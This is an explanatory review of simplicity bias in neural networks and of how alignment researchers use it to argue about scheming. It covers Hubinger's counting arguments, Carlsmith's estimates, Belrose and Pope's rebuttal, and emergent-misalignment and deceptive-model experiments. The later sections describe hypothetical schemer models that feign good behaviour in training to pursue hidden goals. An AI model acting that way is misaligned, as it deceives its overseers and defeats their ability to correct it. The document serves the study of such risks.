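LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two input bits match. A third bit agrees with the label in all but a small fraction λ of examples. They proved that SGD learns the third bit first. If λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, the network still relies on this shortcut at a point in training when it would have learned the correct rule without it. Its accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails. This happens because examples that the shortcut already classifies confidently contribute very little to the gradient, so the network almost stops learning the correct rule.

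LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when λ stays fixed, the network eventually learns the correct rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how this could happen: as the gradient from the ordinary examples fades, the exceptions supply a growing share of the remaining gradient, which can be enough to move a capable model beyond the shortcut. Both findings agree with the compression account, in which the value of a complex feature depends on how many exceptions it explains.

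The compression account assumes that training finds the rule that compresses the data most, but sometimes training fails to find it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to compute the parity of a hidden half of 18 input bits. After 10,000 training steps, a model trained on 8,000 examples reached 75.7% accuracy on new data, while a model trained on 80,000 examples stayed at chance, even on its training data. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the second model reached 100%. More data can therefore delay the learning of a complex feature even if it favours that feature in principle.

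### Changing the bias by design

Designers can also change which functions are simple for a network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its summed input. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable curve made of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from fresh weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

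For image classification, the procedure gained very little. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Other tasks benefited from a weaker preference for simplicity. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned curves closed the gap. The level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied by dataset. On modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, networks with learned curves converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks.

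Teney and colleagues also used a ten-class version of the images that combine digits and photographs. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digits and scored at chance when only the photographs were informative. An activation function tuned for the photographs made the network rely more on them, although Shah and colleagues had seen no effect from switching between standard activation functions. With enough training, however, the network again relied mainly on the digits. Tuning the function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the designers had to know beforehand which feature they wanted the network to use.

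*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to transformers. The modified models learned four-digit addition and short nested calculations two to three times faster than standard ones. Few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the specialized designs did worse on those tasks than the standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but transferred much better between datasets.

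The choice of optimizer can help or harm in the same way. Dragutinović and colleagues added a misleading pixel to MNIST digits and found that SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

### Transformers and noisy inputs

Noise in the inputs can make a transformer's bias toward simple functions harmful instead of helpful. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on strings of bits after flipping some of the bits at random. The labels came from the original strings, and they tested whether a model would learn the rule that holds for clean inputs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network with a weaker preference for low-sensitivity functions, whose output seldom changes when one bit flips.

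When the rule was a majority vote among five of 20 bits, the median transformer did better at modest noise levels than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits from noisy data more often than LSTMs did. These rules are unusual because the function that best predicts the label from noisy inputs is the rule itself. For most rules, noise blurs neighbouring inputs together, and the best predictor is a smoother function than the rule. On 3,200 randomly generated rules, transformers predicted noisy data almost as well as possible but generally failed to recover the rule for clean data.

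That failure alone is not evidence of simplicity bias, since any method that minimizes error on noisy data would tend to choose the smoother function. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a rule for which a much smoother alternative predicted the noisy data about equally well. The transformers learned the alternative. When the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity to the training loss, transformers learned the correct rule, but only if the penalty's strength fell within a narrow range. LSTMs failed too, but because they memorized the training data. The effect requires fairly high noise, and natural data may not contain that much.

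Paren found a similar trade-off between transformers and plain fully connected networks. Transformers coped better with unreliable labels, while the plain networks learned complex parities better. One test combined five simple features, each right 60% of the time, with a complex feature that was always right. When every batch contained new examples, so memorizing was impossible, the plain networks improved but the transformers often got worse. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and regularization.

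## What alignment arguments infer about an AI system's goals

When two features predict every training label equally well, a network's inductive bias decides which one it uses. Some alignment researchers reason about goals in the same way. Suppose developers reward an AI agent for collecting gold coins. The agent would earn the same reward if it wanted coins, if it wanted the reward itself, or if it wanted something unrelated and collected coins only so that its developers would keep it and deploy it. Its behaviour in training cannot show which of these is true. The argument then has three steps:

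1. Many goals would produce the same good behaviour in training.
2. Among solutions that perform equally well, training favours the simplest.
3. The system will therefore probably end up with the simplest goal that produces good behaviour.

People who accept all three steps still disagree about which goal is simplest. The experiments on simplicity bias also do not establish the second step. They measured the complexity of input-output behaviour, whereas the argument depends on how a model produces that behaviour internally.

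### Why a scheming model might be simpler

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because this serves a goal its developers did not intend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) quotes an early argument for expecting schemers, which Mark Xu made in 2020. Xu argued that a capable model pursues many things only as means to something else, so a model that optimizes for the objective its developers chose is probably doing so as a means too.

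Evan Hubinger made a fuller case in a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris that compares the developers to the Christian God looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to find out what it says and do that, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell, whatever else he may care about. The corresponding AI models are, respectively, one with the intended goal built in, one that aims at whatever its developers want, and a schemer.

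The counting argument is that there is only one way for a model to hold the intended goal itself (a "Christ") and a few ways to defer to what the developers want (a "Luther"), but a vast number of ways to play along for the sake of another goal (a "Pascal"), because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do so. Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing objectives, and an objective. All three kinds of model need much the same world model and procedure, so they differ in complexity mainly in their objectives. A Christ has to store the whole intended goal and a Luther a reliable way of identifying what the developers want, while a Pascal can store the simplest long-term goal. A more complex intended goal makes the first two objectives longer and leaves the third unchanged. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra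 bit, an objective 20 bits shorter would be about a million times as probable.

Hubinger argues that a schemer has little or no advantage in simplicity if the training objective is itself very simple, such as predicting text. He also argues that a schemer has to work out, each time it runs, what its developers want and why it should comply. This takes extra computation, so a preference for fast algorithms would count against it.

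The simplicity argument also assumes that training reaches roughly the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger supports this assumption with Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and random sampling tend to produce the same functions. The later results on initialization and optimizers make this evidence weaker than it seemed in 2022.

Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where the path of training affects the final model. Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for the intended goal. A proxy that agrees with the goal in 99% of cases leaves few errors for gradient descent to correct. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including that it is in training. Turning the proxy into a long-term goal would then give the model a reason to do exactly what its trainers want, and Hubinger thinks this is a smaller change than perfecting the proxy. This argument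 depends on the order in which a model learns things, so evidence about simplicity bias does little to support or undermine it.

### How large the advantage could be

Carlsmith accepts that schemers may have simpler goals but doubts that the difference matters much. He first considers two ways simplicity could affect training. It might matter only through reward, because a simpler goal uses fewer parameters and leaves more for other work. Or it might be an extra criterion that favors simpler goals even among models that earn the same reward. Inductive bias, as the term applies to the earlier experiments, is of this second kind.

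Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer would save. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to imitate it. The relevant parameters are the ones that turn a concept the model already has into its goal. In a toy picture, the goal is a pointer to an entry in the model's database of concepts, and a 50-bit pointer can pick out any of 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

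A difference of 50 parameters is negligible if training favors simpler goals only because they help the model get more reward. But if training also favors simplicity for its own sake, under a prior that falls like 2^−K with description length K, a goal that is 50 bits shorter would be about 10^15 times as probable, other things being equal. The evidence for such a prior comes from the outputs of small random networks, and it does not show that the length of an internal pointer affects anything. Carlsmith's estimate and Hubinger's argument concern different mechanisms, so the arithmetic in both can be correct.

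Scheming might also require extra parameters for reasoning about reward and about when to defect, which could offset the advantage of a simpler goal. The simplicity argument also oddly implies that if training selects the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it takes, that goal could be unrelated to the training data. An agent trained to collect coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest goal. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but that would also favor an aligned model, since the intended goal is prominent in training too.

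The strict counting argument treats every model that earns high reward as equally likely, and Carlsmith sees no good reason to believe this. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the space of remaining goals, 100 steps of selection would cancel the difference, and a large training run may have over a million steps. Training would have to select against schemers for some reason, such as the extra computation that scheming requires. Carlsmith does accept a "hazy" version of the argument, though he calls it unprincipled and informal. In this version, many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid it.

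### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. The vast majority of functions that fit the training data are wrong about new data, so by that logic training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. Their counterexample is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalized to new ones. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. The share of them that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute.

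Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it does not" gives every event a probability of one half. They also object to counting goals in particular, because they see a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour rather than a separate part of the model that training fills with one of many candidates.

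Carlsmith replied that a failed prediction about overfitting does not make the reasoning worthless. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate out there. Chinese is a sensible guess. If we then learn that Bob went golfing the week before, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure but very little about his taste in food. To get from "SGD avoids overfitting" to "SGD avoids schemers", someone has to name a property that SGD prefers and that schemers lack. Similar behaviour in training and deployment does not qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but whether schemers lack it is the original question.

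Neural networks prefer low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. Belrose and Pope argue that this preference makes scheming less likely, because a schemer has to switch abruptly from good behaviour to bad on subtle signs that it can get away with it. This is the most promising part of their case because researchers have tested this measure of simplicity on real networks. Applying it to scheming is still an extrapolation. A single word in a prompt can reverse the right answer, so a capable language model has to respond sharply to some small changes whatever its goals are.

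They argue in their second, weaker parody that overfitting networks should be favored for their simplicity because they can output a constant on everything outside the training set. Carlsmith replied that fitting the data and then switching to a different function does not seem simple. The addition example supports him, since storing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits and a program that adds needs far fewer.

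### Functions, parameter settings and programs

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had wrongly counted functions, when the counting arguments he defends are about parameter settings. He illustrated the difference with computer programs. Adding comments or other useless code to a short program makes it longer without changing what it does. If the shortest program for a function has k bits, then roughly 2^(n−k) of the 2^n programs of length n compute it, a share of 2^−k. Simple functions therefore account for most programs even though they are a tiny minority of functions. A counting argument of this kind predicts generalization, so Belrose and Pope's parody of it fails.

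The correction defends counting arguments in general, but it does not show that a count would favor schemers. Belrose objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs of varying length, so she saw no reason for results about programs to carry over. Hubinger said that he could restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. He agreed that Kolmogorov complexity gets some facts about networks badly wrong, and he did not claim to have proved that deception is likely. He argued that using a formalism exposes mistakes in reasoning, such as counting functions instead of parameter settings.

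The right test would be to compare the volume of parameter space that produces schemers with the volume that produces aligned models. Researchers estimated such volumes for seven-input functions by drawing random parameters and tallying the results. Nobody can do the same for capable language models, because a random draw will in practice never produce one. Gradient descent also does not sample parameter settings in proportion to volume, as the comparisons with guess and check showed.

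In a 2023 exchange, Belrose and Hubinger meant different things by simplicity. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that secret plots do nothing to improve performance. In the comments she added that a simplicity prior seemed like good news for alignment. Hubinger replied that essentially all his hope for the inductive biases of networks came from their *not* being like a true simplicity prior. Belrose answered that she had never meant program length and would be shocked if the bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. She was relying on a preference for low-frequency functions, while Hubinger was worried about a preference for short programs. The two preferences can conflict, as with the parity function, which has a short program but is high-frequency.

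### What training selects in practice

Hubinger describes an older experiment in which training produced an unintended rule. Researchers trained an agent to fetch the coin in CoinRun, a video game, but always placed the coin at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of learning to fetch the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. The agent closely resembles an image classifier that relies on colour and ignores shape.

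In CoinRun, moving the coin around during training would expose the agent's error, and the agent could learn to fetch the coin. A schemer would already know that rule and would fetch the coin wherever it was. CoinRun is therefore evidence that training can produce a simple proxy when the proxy fits the data, but not that training produces a hidden motive once the data rule the proxy out.

More recent evidence comes from emergent misalignment in language models, where fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow field makes it give harmful answers in unrelated fields. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this for GPT-4o after training on bad advice in several fields, but not after training on the corresponding good advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice had the same effect.

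In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why a model trained on bad advice in one field becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning to give bad advice only in that field. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They tried to confine the effect to medicine by adding good advice from other fields, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they added enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

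They obtained a narrow solution by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With both solutions in hand, they made three comparisons:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and measured the error on the training data. The general solution reached a lower error with a smaller change to the parameters.
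- **Stability.** They mixed random noise into each learned change. For any given amount of noise, the error of the narrow solution rose faster.
- **Persistence.** They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The model went back to being generally misaligned.

The results held for three fine-tuning methods, from a single added vector to a larger set of adjustable weights. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) extends the work with new datasets and reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment. Most arguments about scheming rely on the same kind of expert intuition about inductive bias.

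The general solution, "give bad advice", is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical", but it also fitted the training data better, so this is not a case of simplicity bias deciding between equally good fits. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to detect that a question is medical. Each time it fails to, it gives a very low probability to the bad answer in the training data, which the training loss penalizes heavily. This explanation is closer to Carlsmith's first mechanism, in which simplicity matters because it improves performance. Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that none of 29 learning schedules for one model and one dataset gave better broad alignment together with a similar or lower training loss.

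Emergent misalignment may also not be robust. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered almost immediately, but attributed most of this recovery to differences in response length in the training data. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Behavior that depends so much on response length is weak evidence of what a model fundamentally prefers.

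The fine-tuning results are ambiguous evidence about scheming. A schemer behaves well in some circumstances and badly in others, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that such conditional behaviour was hard to train and easy to lose. This supports Belrose and Pope's argument. But a commenter on their post pointed out that some unconditional traits produce conditional behaviour. A model that generally does whatever training rewards will behave differently when its estimate of what is rewarded changes, without a separate rule for each case. Whether a schemer counts as simple depends on whether training has to produce the switch in behaviour directly or the switch follows from a goal.

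None of these models was a schemer. They gave bad advice because their training data contained it, and they did not hide it. The same is partly true of the experiments Hubinger has pointed to as evidence, in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained models to reason deceptively. Safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. This is evidence about whether training would remove a schemer, but it leaves open whether training would produce one.

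Most of the fine-tuning evidence concerns behaviour, in the form of answers to test questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also altered models' parameters. Their models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, whether trained with a strong penalty or a weaker one. When they scaled up the learned change in the parameters, general misalignment appeared in the models trained with the weaker penalty but not in those trained with the strong one. The models had therefore learned different things despite their identical scores on the general questions, and the difference showed only when their parameters were altered.
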